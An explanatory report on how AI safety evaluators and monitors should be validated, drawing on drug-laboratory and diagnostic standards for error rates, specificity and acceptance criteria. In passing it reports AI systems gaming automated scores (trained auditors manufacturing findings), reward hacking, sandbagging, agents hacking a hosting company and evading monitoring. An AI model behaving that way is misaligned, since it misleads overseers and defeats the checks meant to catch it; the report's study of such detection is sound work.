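# What a formal validation protocol for AI safety evaluators should require

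## What is an AI safety evaluator, and how are its errors counted?

An AI safety evaluator is an automated system that labels or scores the safety of what another AI system has written or done. Some evaluators are small classifiers trained for this task, and others are general-purpose language models given written instructions. When a developer reports that a chatbot complied with 3% of harmful requests, the figure usually comes from an evaluator, since nobody read all the answers. Analytical laboratories, which test drinking water for lead or medicines for impurities, also use methods that can give wrong results, and they may not rely on a method until a written study, called a validation, has shown that it is fit for its purpose. Whether safety evaluators also need validation, and which parts of it make sense for them, depends first on what evaluators are and how they fail.

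### Kinds of evaluator

The crudest evaluators search a response for set phrases, such as an apology that signals a refusal, and they do badly. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) ran a phrase detector alongside a language model on the same responses. The detector labelled fewer than 1% of them unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

A trained classifier is a model, now often a small language model, trained on labelled examples to give one of a fixed set of answers. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard are widely used, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on retrieved documents, shows how much their outputs differ. Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe" based on a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons. ShieldGemma gives a separate probability for each of four policies (dangerous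 content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), and the study counted a response as unsafe if any of the four exceeded 0.5. WildGuard's categories include misinformation and privacy, for which ShieldGemma has no policy. A response full of invented claims about an election could therefore count as harmful under WildGuard and safe under ShieldGemma without either classifier making a mistake by its own rules.

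A judge is a language model given a rubric and asked for a verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) counts each pairing of a model and a prompt as a separate judge. This is sensible because the paper found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model. The prompt also defines harm, sometimes in very few words. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses one short prompt to score six benchmarks, and the verdict is "yes" if the response gives harmful or actionable help that fulfils the request.

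Rubric graders are judges that score on a finer scale. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines a rubric as a set of discrete scoring levels, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet.

Other evaluators assess agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. A transcript monitor reads the record of a whole session. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that cheat on the scoring of their task ("reward hacking"), the monitor is prompted to give a probability from 0 to 100 that the user would want the transcript flagged. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, applied a more elaborate rubric to 8,600 real coding sessions. The rubric's decision procedure ends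 in a yes-or-no flag, with additional marks for difficult and severe cases.

The evaluator also includes the code around the model. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of a cheaper way to run large models, cut each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before passing it to Llama Guard, and to 512 for a second classifier. It counted any classifier output in an unexpected format as "safe", but only one of 213,816 Llama Guard outputs fell into this category. Truncation can matter more, because if the harmful part of an answer starts at token 600, the second classifier never receives it.

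### Four uses

A developer may use evaluators in several ways at once. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and monitoring of internal deployments as separate ways of measuring alignment.

The most familiar use of an evaluator is scoring a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts. The model under test answers the prompts, the evaluator labels the answers, and the researchers report an overall figure such as the attack success rate. This rate is the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that the evaluator counts as successful. Individual mistakes matter here only through their effect on the overall figure, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

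Mistakes in a live filter don't cancel out, because each one affects a particular user or lets a particular attack through. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a filter with two stages. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, and a more powerful classifier examines only the suspicious exchanges. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on this filter, an earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use, while the newer filter has a refusal rate of 0.05%. Over a million exchanges, those rates amount to 3,800 and 500 refusals.

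Monitoring agents is similar to filtering, but the material is longer and a person usually handles the last step. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that reviewed sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers. By October the company had more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

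An evaluator can also supply a training signal. This is its most demanding use, because the model being trained earns reward for finding the evaluator's errors, whereas in a benchmark those errors only distort the score. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors, which question another model to uncover hidden behaviour, by rewarding them based on automated scores. Under the first two scoring schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, though the researchers still had to include targets with no hidden behaviour to keep false positives low.

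### Why people do not label everything by hand

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) regard human evaluation as ideal but infeasible at the scale of benchmarking and live filtering. At thirty seconds per answer, one person would need about 1,780 hours, most of a working year, to produce the 213,816 verdicts for one paper, *SafeStart*.

Agent transcripts are even harder to review. Hall and Thompson (2026) describe in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* how the evaluation group METR investigated an incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis to review them, and warned that the agents doing the analysis might have made errors that nobody caught.

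Human labels still have a role, but a smaller one: people label a sample, and researchers compare the evaluator's verdicts with it.

### The table of verdict against truth

If an evaluator gives each item one of two verdicts, and the correct verdict is known, there are four possible outcomes. For example, an evaluator might flag 90% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the safe ones in a set of 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful.

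| | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 198 (false positives) | 288 |
| Passed | 10 (false negatives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of truly harmful items that the evaluator flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe items that it flags, 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Each rate is calculated from a single column, which contains only one kind of item, so adding more safe outputs of the same sort doesn't change any of them.

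Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Here it is 90 of 288, or 31%, so more than two in three flags are false alarms. Precision is this low, even for an evaluator that seems good, because prevalence, the share of items in the set that are truly harmful, is low. Safe outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the safe ones produces many false alarms. At a prevalence of 50%, the same evaluator's precision would be 98%.

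The reported rate also goes wrong. Someone who counts flags will announce that 2.88% of outputs are harmful, when the truth is 1%. In general:

reported rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

The evaluator's reported rate of harm is therefore 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, compared with a true rate of 0.01. Misses lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it. For this evaluator, the two effects cancel out at a prevalence of one in six, so it overstates the rate of harm when prevalence is lower than that and understates it when prevalence is higher.

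Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. The evaluator in the example is right 97.9% of the time, but an evaluator that passed everything, and so caught nothing, would be right 99% of the time.

Published error rates often come from test sets in which harmful items are common. Eiras and colleagues tested four open evaluators on 100 model responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. The first two columns below give the rates they measured. The other two are calculated from these, assuming the error rates stay the same when harm becomes rare.

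| Evaluator | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 80% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 4% | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 89% | 8% |

The last column probably understates how well these evaluators would do on everyday traffic. Much of the test set comes from collections of harmful requests, and the evaluators should wrongly flag replies to ordinary questions less often. But the size of that improvement can't be measured with this test set. The effect is also not limited to automated systems. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) calculates that, at 1% prevalence, only about 1.6% of the audits its auditors flagged would involve real sabotage.

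False positive rates also vary widely between judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measured rates from 3% to 90% across 20 judge set-ups on conversations between people and AI companions. Two set-ups of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had rates of 69% and 12%. A low rate alone doesn't show that an evaluator is good, since one that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

The two rates must be reported together because many evaluators produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Hall and Thompson fixed the false positive rate at 5% and found that the strongest AI auditors then caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. They conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how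 common bad behaviour is, but not yet feasible where someone must catch nearly every case. An estimate of prevalence is sound only if the analyst allows for the evaluator's errors, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does using a small labelled set. At 1% prevalence, for example, a 5% false positive rate yields 495 false alarms in 10,000 transcripts and at most 100 correct flags, so the raw count of flags would overstate the problem about sixfold.

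Zhang's results are a real case of low prevalence. The judge flagged severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection. On its own, that figure could be almost entirely false alarms, since an evaluator with a 2% false positive rate would flag about as many sessions in perfectly clean data. But the same judge flagged 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, so its false positive rate on that traffic must be close to zero. This makes the 1.9% much more believable, provided the judge's false positive rate is similar on the public collection. Zhang had also refined the rubric to avoid false positives among severe cases.

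### Two meanings of "specificity"

In medicine and statistics, specificity is the true negative rate, the share of healthy patients whom a test correctly clears. AI researchers have mostly adopted this usage. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for example, uses the word to mean the share of benign inputs that a judge lets pass. The evaluator in the example has a specificity of 98% in this sense.

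Chemists use "specific" differently, to describe a method that responds to the measurand, the exact property it is meant to measure, and not to other features of the sample. A test for lead in water that also reacts to zinc lacks specificity, and the zinc is called an interference. A safety evaluator would have the corresponding fault if its verdict changed with the tone or length of an answer while the harm in it stayed the same.

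An evaluator can have a high true negative rate without being specific in the chemist's sense. It could clear 98% of the safe items in a test set and still flag every innocent question about medication, if the set contained few of them. Interference can also make a harmful answer look safe, and the true negative rate does not count such errors because it covers only safe items. From here on, this report uses "specificity" in the chemist's sense and calls the medical quantity the "true negative rate".

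### The evaluator and the benchmark's questions

A safety evaluation can mislead even when its judge scores every response correctly, if the benchmark doesn't test what it claims to measure. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore treats the benchmark and the judge separately. To check a benchmark, the tester asks what it claims to measure, inspects the items where possible, and considers whether models have already seen them in training. To check a judge, the tester compares its verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample.

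*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* separated the properties of its dataset from the error of its judge. The study reworded harmful requests in several ways to see whether models would answer differently. The judge rated each rewording once for whether it kept the original intent, which the study treated as a property of the dataset. To bound the judge's own error, the study had a second judge from a different vendor rescore 250 of the responses.

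Mislabelled questions can make a benchmark's results wrong even when the evaluator makes no errors. One of the judges in *Safety Mid-Training* decides whether a response is an answer or a refusal, and the benchmark's label for the request determines which of the two is correct. If a harmless question is labelled harmful, a helpful answer to it counts as a successful attack, even though the judge correctly classified the response as an answer.

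## How do laboratories validate a test method before relying on it?

Drug companies test their own products, and regulators accept the results only if the company can show that the tests work. The main rules for this come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common technical requirements. The European edition, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), took effect in June 2024. It covers the tests that companies run before releasing a batch of medicine and to check how well the medicine keeps. The numbers in the guideline are defaults, since a company may take another approach with scientific justification.

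### Purpose and protocol

A laboratory starts from what it needs to find out. Suppose a tablet may contain at most 0.20% of a harmful by-product, and the company must report any amount of 0.05% or more. For an impurity, the guideline suggests validating the method from the reporting threshold to 120% of the permitted limit, here 0.05% to 0.24%. The laboratory doesn't need to know how the method would perform on a tablet containing 5%.

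Before the experiments, the laboratory writes a protocol that states the purpose of the method, the properties to test (such as accuracy) and the acceptance criterion for each. For accuracy, the criterion might be that the average result falls within 10% of the true amount. If the laboratory chose this limit after seeing its results, it could always choose one that the method met.

The guideline contains no recommended limits. In European Pharmaceutical Review, experts from the US Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, list this as one of the guideline's gaps. During the consultation on the draft, the vaccine maker Moderna asked for recommended limits for complex biological methods, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2022). A proposed revision of the American rules, USP's *〈1225〉 Validation of Compendial Procedures*, would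 add ways to determine such limits.

A good reason not to fix one limit for everybody is that an error harmless in one product may be dangerous in another. A drug company submits its validation data to a regulator, who can object to a limit that is too generous, but an AI developer that sets the limits for its own safety evaluator may have nobody who can object.

### Which tests the purpose requires

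The guideline's central table matches validation tests to the method's purpose. In this table, an assay measures the content or potency of a medicine. The detection limit is the smallest amount a method can reliably detect, and the quantitation limit is the smallest amount it can measure with suitable accuracy and precision.

| | Identity test | Limit test for an impurity | Quantitative impurity test | Assay |
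|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this the right substance? | Is there too much of the impurity? | How much of the impurity is there? | How much active ingredient is there? |
| Specificity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibrated response | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower limit | No | Detection limit | Quantitation limit | No |
| Accuracy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeatability and intermediate precision | No | No | Yes | Yes |

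"Yes" means that laboratories normally run the test for that purpose. An identity test doesn't measure amounts. Its main risk is mistaking a similar substance for the right one, so the laboratory tries it on samples with the substance, samples without it, and chemically similar materials. A limit test must also detect small quantities. If a method reports a number, the laboratory has to show that the number is accurate and that repeating the test gives the same result. The laboratory doesn't need to establish a lower limit for an assay because the amount of active ingredient is never close to zero. If a method isn't specific enough, the laboratory can add a second one to compensate.

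A yes-or-no safety classifier is closer to a limit test than to an identity test, even though it puts each response into a category. The harm may be one sentence in a long and otherwise useful answer, so it matters how little harmful content the classifier can detect. Neither type of test has to be validated for precision, but a classifier should be if its verdict on the same response may change from one run to the next.

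Accreditation bodies, which certify that laboratories are competent, allow some discretion over repeatability testing. Luxembourg's OLAS asks for repeatability in yes-or-no testing methods "if appropriate" in its *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019). For medical laboratories, it adds that repeatability tests can be useful if a yes-or-no method has a quantitative component. ShieldGemma's probabilities are such a component.

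A judge that scores on a graded rubric is more like an assay, and it needs evidence of accuracy and precision along its whole scale. The requirement for a calibrated response is harder to apply to such a judge. A chemist expects twice the amount of a substance to give twice the result, but a rubric score of 4 needn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 2. A laboratory could instead include items from every level and check whether the judge can tell neighbouring levels apart.

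A reported failure rate describes a whole set of outputs, so the "sample" is the set. According to a footnote to the table, other quantitative measurements can follow the impurity column if they come close to the method's lower limit, and the assay column otherwise. An attack success rate of 60% on a benchmark would count as an assay. A rate of one harmful output in 10,000 would count as an impurity test, so the developer would have to establish a quantitation limit. The same classifier may therefore need two validations, one as a filter for single responses and one as part of the instrument that measures a rate.

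### The experiments

The guideline's minimums are small. For the tablet, they could lead to the following plan:

| Property | Recommended amount of data | Possible plan for the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity of the response | At least five levels | 0.05%, 0.10%, 0.15%, 0.20% and 0.24% |
| Accuracy | For example, three levels with three replicates each | Three samples each at 0.05%, 0.15% and 0.24% |
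| Repeatability | At least nine determinations across the range, or six at the full test concentration | The same nine samples |
| Intermediate precision | No fixed number; vary days, analysts and equipment as relevant | A second analyst repeats the work on another day |

The plan leaves out robustness because laboratories usually study it earlier, while they develop the method. A regulatory submission usually doesn't require trials between laboratories.

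To judge accuracy, the analyst needs samples whose true content is known. The analyst can make these in a spiking study, by adding a measured quantity of the by-product to material that contains everything else in the tablet. Alternatively, the analyst can compare the method's results with the known value of a reference material or with the results of a second, independent method. The laboratory then reports either the percentage of the added amount that the method recovered or the difference between the average result and the true value. It also reports a confidence interval. Both the average and the interval should be compatible with the acceptance criterion.

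These two ways of reporting accuracy can give very different impressions of a safety evaluator. The evaluator in the earlier example would report a failure rate of 2% for a set with no harmful outputs, all of it false alarms, and 2.88% for a set in which 1% are harmful. The second figure is almost three times the true rate, but subtracting the first from it gives a recovery of 0.88 of the added percentage point, or 88%, which sounds respectable. Because the subtraction removes most of the false alarms from the result, a protocol for failure rates should call for the difference from the true value.

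Nine determinations would also be far too few for a yes-or-no evaluator. Nine chemical determinations give a rough idea of the scatter because each yields a number, but a verdict is only right or wrong. If a classifier flagged nine out of nine harmful items, its real miss rate could still be as high as 28% (the upper 95% confidence bound). It would have to flag 59 out of 59 to show, with the same confidence, a miss rate of about 5% or less. The rule about confidence intervals is more applicable to these evaluators than the sample sizes are, because it requires the laboratory to collect more data when each result contains less information.

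The number of replicates in a validation should match routine use. If a developer normally asks a judge for one verdict per response, a validation that takes the majority of five verdicts would make the judge look more reliable than it is in routine use. The guideline allows a different number if the laboratory justifies it, though the USP experts think the passage may confuse readers on this point.

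### Methods that learn from data

Some chemical methods closely resemble trained classifiers. A near-infrared instrument records how a tablet responds to light at many wavelengths, and a statistical model fitted to tablets of known content estimates the tablet's content from the readings. The guideline calls such methods multivariate. It was revised partly to cover spectroscopic data that often need them, according to *ICH adopts final Text of Q2(R2) and Q14 Guidelines*, a trade news report.

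Laboratories develop these methods in two phases. First they fit the model to calibration data and tune it on test data, which may be a rotating part of the calibration set. Then they validate the finished model on independent samples and compare its performance with criteria set beforehand. They can't reuse the tuning data for validation, because they have already chosen the model that does best on those data.

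The rule applies to prompted judges too, even if nobody has trained them for the task. A researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with 200 human labels has tuned the judge on those labels. The judge will probably do less well on new responses, so the researcher needs a fresh set of labeled responses to measure its performance.

"Independent" here means only that the samples are not in the calibration set. They may come from the same batch. By that definition, a developer could hold back a tenth of a collection of harmful requests and validate a classifier on that tenth, even if the whole collection used the same few styles of attack. In the guideline's example of a near-infrared method, the measurements are sensitive to changes in the tablet beyond the variation in the calibration set, so the data should include tablets that differ in, for instance, hardness and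 water content.

The true values for these samples typically come from a reference procedure, which should perform at least as well as the laboratory expects the new method to. If the method sorts samples into categories, the laboratory can measure accuracy by the misclassification rate. The guideline's multivariate rules therefore require an accuracy test for a trained safety classifier, although the main table's identity and limit columns do not include one.

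### The report and what follows it

The laboratory summarises the results in a validation report. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) lists what the records must contain, including the method and its equipment, the intended use and types of sample, the measured performance and how the laboratory calculated it, the criteria, and a conclusion on whether the method is fit for purpose. A competent person must review and authorise the report, and the raw data should be available.

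Once a method is in routine use, laboratories regularly run system suitability tests to check that it still performs. After a change to the product, the process or the method, the laboratory may have to repeat all or part of the validation, depending on which properties the change affects. The ECA Foundation, a pharmaceutical quality group, complained during the consultation that the draft guideline ignored routine use, "the most important and longest phase of the life cycle". The final guideline has a short section on changes, but the USP experts think its companion guideline on method development still has too little on continuous monitoring, and USP has proposed a separate chapter on it.

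### Validation and verification

Few laboratories invent all their own methods, and repeating a full validation for each borrowed one would waste effort. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), therefore distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means providing objective evidence that something meets specified requirements. Validation is "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". A kitchen scale specified as accurate to 5 grams passes verification if it meets that specification, but it would fail validation for weighing out a 500-milligram dose of medicine because that use requires much greater accuracy.

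A laboratory that adopts a standard method unchanged only has to verify that it can achieve the method's documented performance. It must validate methods it develops itself, standard methods it has modified, and standard methods it uses outside their intended scope. For commercial test kits, the Standards Council of Canada accepts verification if a third party has evaluated the kit, but requires validation if the kit has no performance data for the type of sample in question.

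A team that writes its own judge prompt has an in-house method and would need to validate it fully. A team that downloads Llama Guard is more like a laboratory that buys a test kit. The study by Eiras and colleagues, which used 100 responses, is a sort of third-party evaluation, but it would hardly cover screening medical advice in Portuguese. If the team rewrites the classifier's list of hazards, it has modified the method and must validate it again.

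Accreditation bodies disagree about how to treat methods from scientific papers, which matters here because many judges come from papers. In Canada, such a method needs validation even if the paper includes performance data. OLAS accepts that publication in a scientific journal can make a method a reference standard, but leaves the decision to its auditors. Under European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods*, a standard needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body, and standard methods should be public and include performance data. The Canadian rule suits safety evaluators best because a paper's error rates were measured on its own set of responses, and another team's responses may be quite different.

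In food testing, the matrix is everything in a sample except what is being measured, and a method that works in one matrix may fail in another. To choose foods for a validation study, laboratories can use a triangle divided into nine sectors according to the relative amounts of fat, protein and carbohydrate. They should also consider samples that are hard to analyse, such as very fatty ones. A similar scheme for safety evaluators might sort responses by language, length and subject.

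ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to be impartial. They must continually identify risks to their impartiality from ownership, management or finances, and show how they eliminate or minimise those risks. The standard doesn't forbid a company from running its own laboratory, so a developer could meet this requirement while evaluating its own models. But it would have to explain what stops commercial pressure from influencing the choice of evaluator or threshold.

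### What medical diagnostics add

Medical tests often sort people by whether they have a condition, so medical laboratories pay more attention to the two error rates. The 2012 edition of ISO 15189, the standard for these laboratories, lists analytical specificity, which includes interfering substances, separately from diagnostic specificity and diagnostic sensitivity. For an evaluator, analytical specificity corresponds to specificity, diagnostic specificity to the true negative rate, and diagnostic sensitivity to the true positive rate. OLAS requires the validation of a yes-or-no medical method to cover both diagnostic rates and robustness. The medical approach fits a safety classifier better than the identity or limit test does because it adds the error rates and still covers interference.

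In medicine, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a diagnostic test should include. The list is meant to reduce incomplete reporting, which makes studies hard to appraise or repeat. It requires researchers to state the test's intended use and clinical role, their objectives and hypotheses, and whether they planned the data collection before or after the test and the reference standard were performed.

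A safety evaluator's role matters because a false alarm does more damage in a live filter than in a monitor whose flags a person reviews. Researchers who already have the verdicts and labels can also select, even unintentionally, the data that make the evaluator look good, so the timing matters too.

STARD sets no minimum level of performance, so researchers could report all 30 items for a judge that wrongly flags 90% of safe conversations and still comply with the standard. To reject that judge, they would also need an acceptance criterion like those drug laboratories write into their protocols.

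## How are AI safety evaluators checked today?

A safety evaluator is usually checked by comparing some of its verdicts with human labels. Its users mostly decide for themselves how many labels to collect and how much disagreement to accept. Several governments published guidance in 2026, but it is voluntary and deals more with testing what AI models can do than with testing whether they behave safely.

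### What people report about their evaluators

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, reviewed how researchers use judges to assess summaries, label data and align models with safety goals. In the workflow they describe, researchers choose criteria, try several models and prompts, then pick one combination and use it to score everything. They then typically measure how well the scores correlate with a reference of their choice, often human judgements.

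Correlation is weak evidence of accuracy. If a judge rates every answer one point more harmful than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs even though every score is wrong. A drug laboratory would catch this error because it compares the average result with the true value.

Researchers sometimes skip the comparison. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, researchers often assume that earlier studies have validated the judge and that it will work equally well on a new task. ISO/IEC 17025, by contrast, requires laboratories to validate a method when they use it outside its intended scope.

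Papers also leave out details readers need to identify the judge. Some name only "ChatGPT", without a version, and others omit settings or parts of the prompt. Error rates can change with the model or prompt, so readers can't tell whether a published validation applies to the judge in the paper. Many researchers test whether the prompt's wording or the order of two answers changes the verdict, but often informally and without consistent records.

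The figures developers publish on their own evaluators may cover only one kind of error. Anthropic's filter, for example, refused 0.05% of production traffic, so it wrongly blocked at most that share. This figure doesn't show how many attacks get through. To measure that, a developer needs a separate test on exchanges already known to be harmful.

Developers can also justify their choice of evaluator by false negative rates alone. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, says the testing toolkit Moonshot pairs a well-known safety benchmark with the classifier Llama Guard 2 because that classifier had lower false negative rates than the alternatives. A fair comparison also needs the false positive rates. Outside researchers can report both, as Eiras and colleagues did for four open evaluators.

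Grading errors can also distort conclusions that seem to have little to do with grading. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, gives an example from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so agents that had confidently solved a task lost the point and looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

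The same researchers used a language model to audit agents' transcripts for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes to an account. The auditor quoted its evidence and rated the severity of each violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations it reported. Their comment gives no error rate for the auditor. Quotations make its verdicts easier to check, but a person who reviews every quotation will still not find the violations it missed.

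### What the guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement, describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and a newer draft covers another type of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until February 2027, is about how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI" stands for superintelligence.)

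In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its best-practice document, which builds on the January draft. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it the Network's first. It is for outside organisations that test AI models with existing benchmarks, and most of the tests it covers measure capabilities. It excludes:

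- tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests
- tests of agents, although many of its practices also apply to them
- tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- advice on building new evaluations or interpreting results.

Most safety evaluators therefore fall outside its formal scope. Its rule on validating judges applies when a judge marks answers to science questions, but not when the same judge assesses whether a chatbot helped someone make a weapon. Validation is at least as necessary for the second task, because people are probably more likely to disagree about harm than about science, and a developer has more to gain from a lenient verdict.

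The document does cover one kind of safety evaluator. It recommends using language models to scan transcripts for cheating, or for signs that the model under test knows it is being tested. It also recommends validating these scanners against human labels.

Singapore's kit covers safety more directly, since it deals with undesirable content, data leaks and attacks on an application. *LLJ Cards* also includes safety among its main uses. Researchers document a judge by answering 45 questions spread across five "cards", much as developers document a model with a model card.

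None of this guidance is binding. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AISI says it hopes that best practice "could later inform formal technical standards", but it is not seeking to mandate requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and, as the Network notes, requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

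### Which outputs people should label

The Network tells testers to compare the grader with human judgements on a representative sample and to check it for bias and calibration. (A grader is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the items it gives a 70% probability of harm are harmful.) IMDA considers it crucial that human experts test a smaller sample of scenarios to ensure that an automated evaluator works as intended, and says that automated evaluators should supplement expert judgement, not replace it.

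The Network doesn't specify the sample size. If 1% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful, a representative sample of 200 will contain only about two harmful outputs, so people who label it will learn a lot about the evaluator's false alarms but almost nothing about its misses. To find the 59 harmful outputs needed to show a miss rate of about 5% or less, they would have to label about 5,900 outputs, which would take 49 hours at thirty seconds each.

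Deliberately adding harmful outputs to the sample takes fewer resources. Chehbouni and colleagues similarly recommend combining a random sample with difficult cases, such as items on which human annotators disagree. This combination is better suited to safety evaluators, provided researchers report results for the two parts separately. Difficult cases make an evaluator look worse than it would be in ordinary use, while extra harmful items raise its precision.

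IMDA recommends testing an application with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It would be a mistake to use these sample sizes for checking the evaluator. If experts reviewed 50 verdicts and found no errors, the evaluator's true error rate could still be almost 6% (the upper 95% confidence bound).

Even the kit's warning about rare failures understates the number of prompts needed to detect them. A footnote gives roughly 10,000 as the number needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that many prompts would give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. The calculation also assumes a perfect evaluator. If the evaluator had a false positive rate of 2%, the one real failure expected in 10,000 prompts would be hidden among about 200 false alarms.

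The guidance contains less on what might mislead an evaluator. IMDA warns that judges can favour longer outputs and give inconsistent verdicts across runs, and that judges trained for one purpose may not generalise well to others. A chemist would call the preference for length an interference. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks, recommends something close to the chemist's requirement: "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For judges, that would include testing them on long harmless answers and short harmful ones.

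The Network also suggests using several judges or rubrics and calculating how often they agree. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret because two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### Keeping tuning and validation apart

Like the drug industry's guideline, the Network's best-practice document separates tuning data from validation data. Testers who adjust prompts, settings or other parts of the protocol should use different data for their final results, and the document calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. The rule appears in a passage on getting the best performance from the tested model, but the document's definition of the protocol includes how outputs are scored, so the rule should also cover the judge's prompt.

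As a starting point, the document suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. If a team divided its human labels for a judge this way, it could have too few left for validation. With 200 labels, it would have at most 60 for the final evaluation. If 30 of those were for harmful outputs and the judge caught them all, its true miss rate could still be almost one in ten. The document adds that these percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

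*LLJ Cards* is less strict on this point. It recommends using the same prototyping dataset to improve a judge and to assess its validity, which a drug laboratory could not do. Another card covers how researchers evaluated the final scores. That evaluation could provide an independent check only if the researchers collect new labels for it.

The two documents come closer to laboratory practice on record-keeping. The Network tells testers to keep the judge's logs along with the model version, the provider, the code and the scoring settings. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask researchers to disclose every model and prompt they tried and, if possible, how well each one did. The number of prompts tried matters because the best of fifty is more likely to have scored well by luck than the best of two.

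### How good is good enough?

These checks can lead to a decision only if someone has said what result would be unacceptable. The Network sets no pass mark for judges. *LLJ Cards* includes a question about when researchers stopped refining the judge, and explains that "good enough" depends on the task. Chehbouni and colleagues add that even moderate agreement with people may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use.

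An imperfect judge can be acceptable if it is accurate enough for its intended use. A judge that misses 30% of harmful outputs may be adequate for ranking ten models by safety, if it misses about the same share for each model. Matching the state of the art is a much weaker reason to accept a judge, because if every available judge missed 30%, none would be safe to use as the only filter on requests for help with weapons.

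IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own safety threshold for an application, because a medical diagnosis tool must be more accurate than one that handles general customer enquiries. Drug laboratories also set their own limits, but they do so before the experiments. AI testers could do the same for their judges by including an acceptance criterion in a preregistered plan. The Network's glossary describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations.

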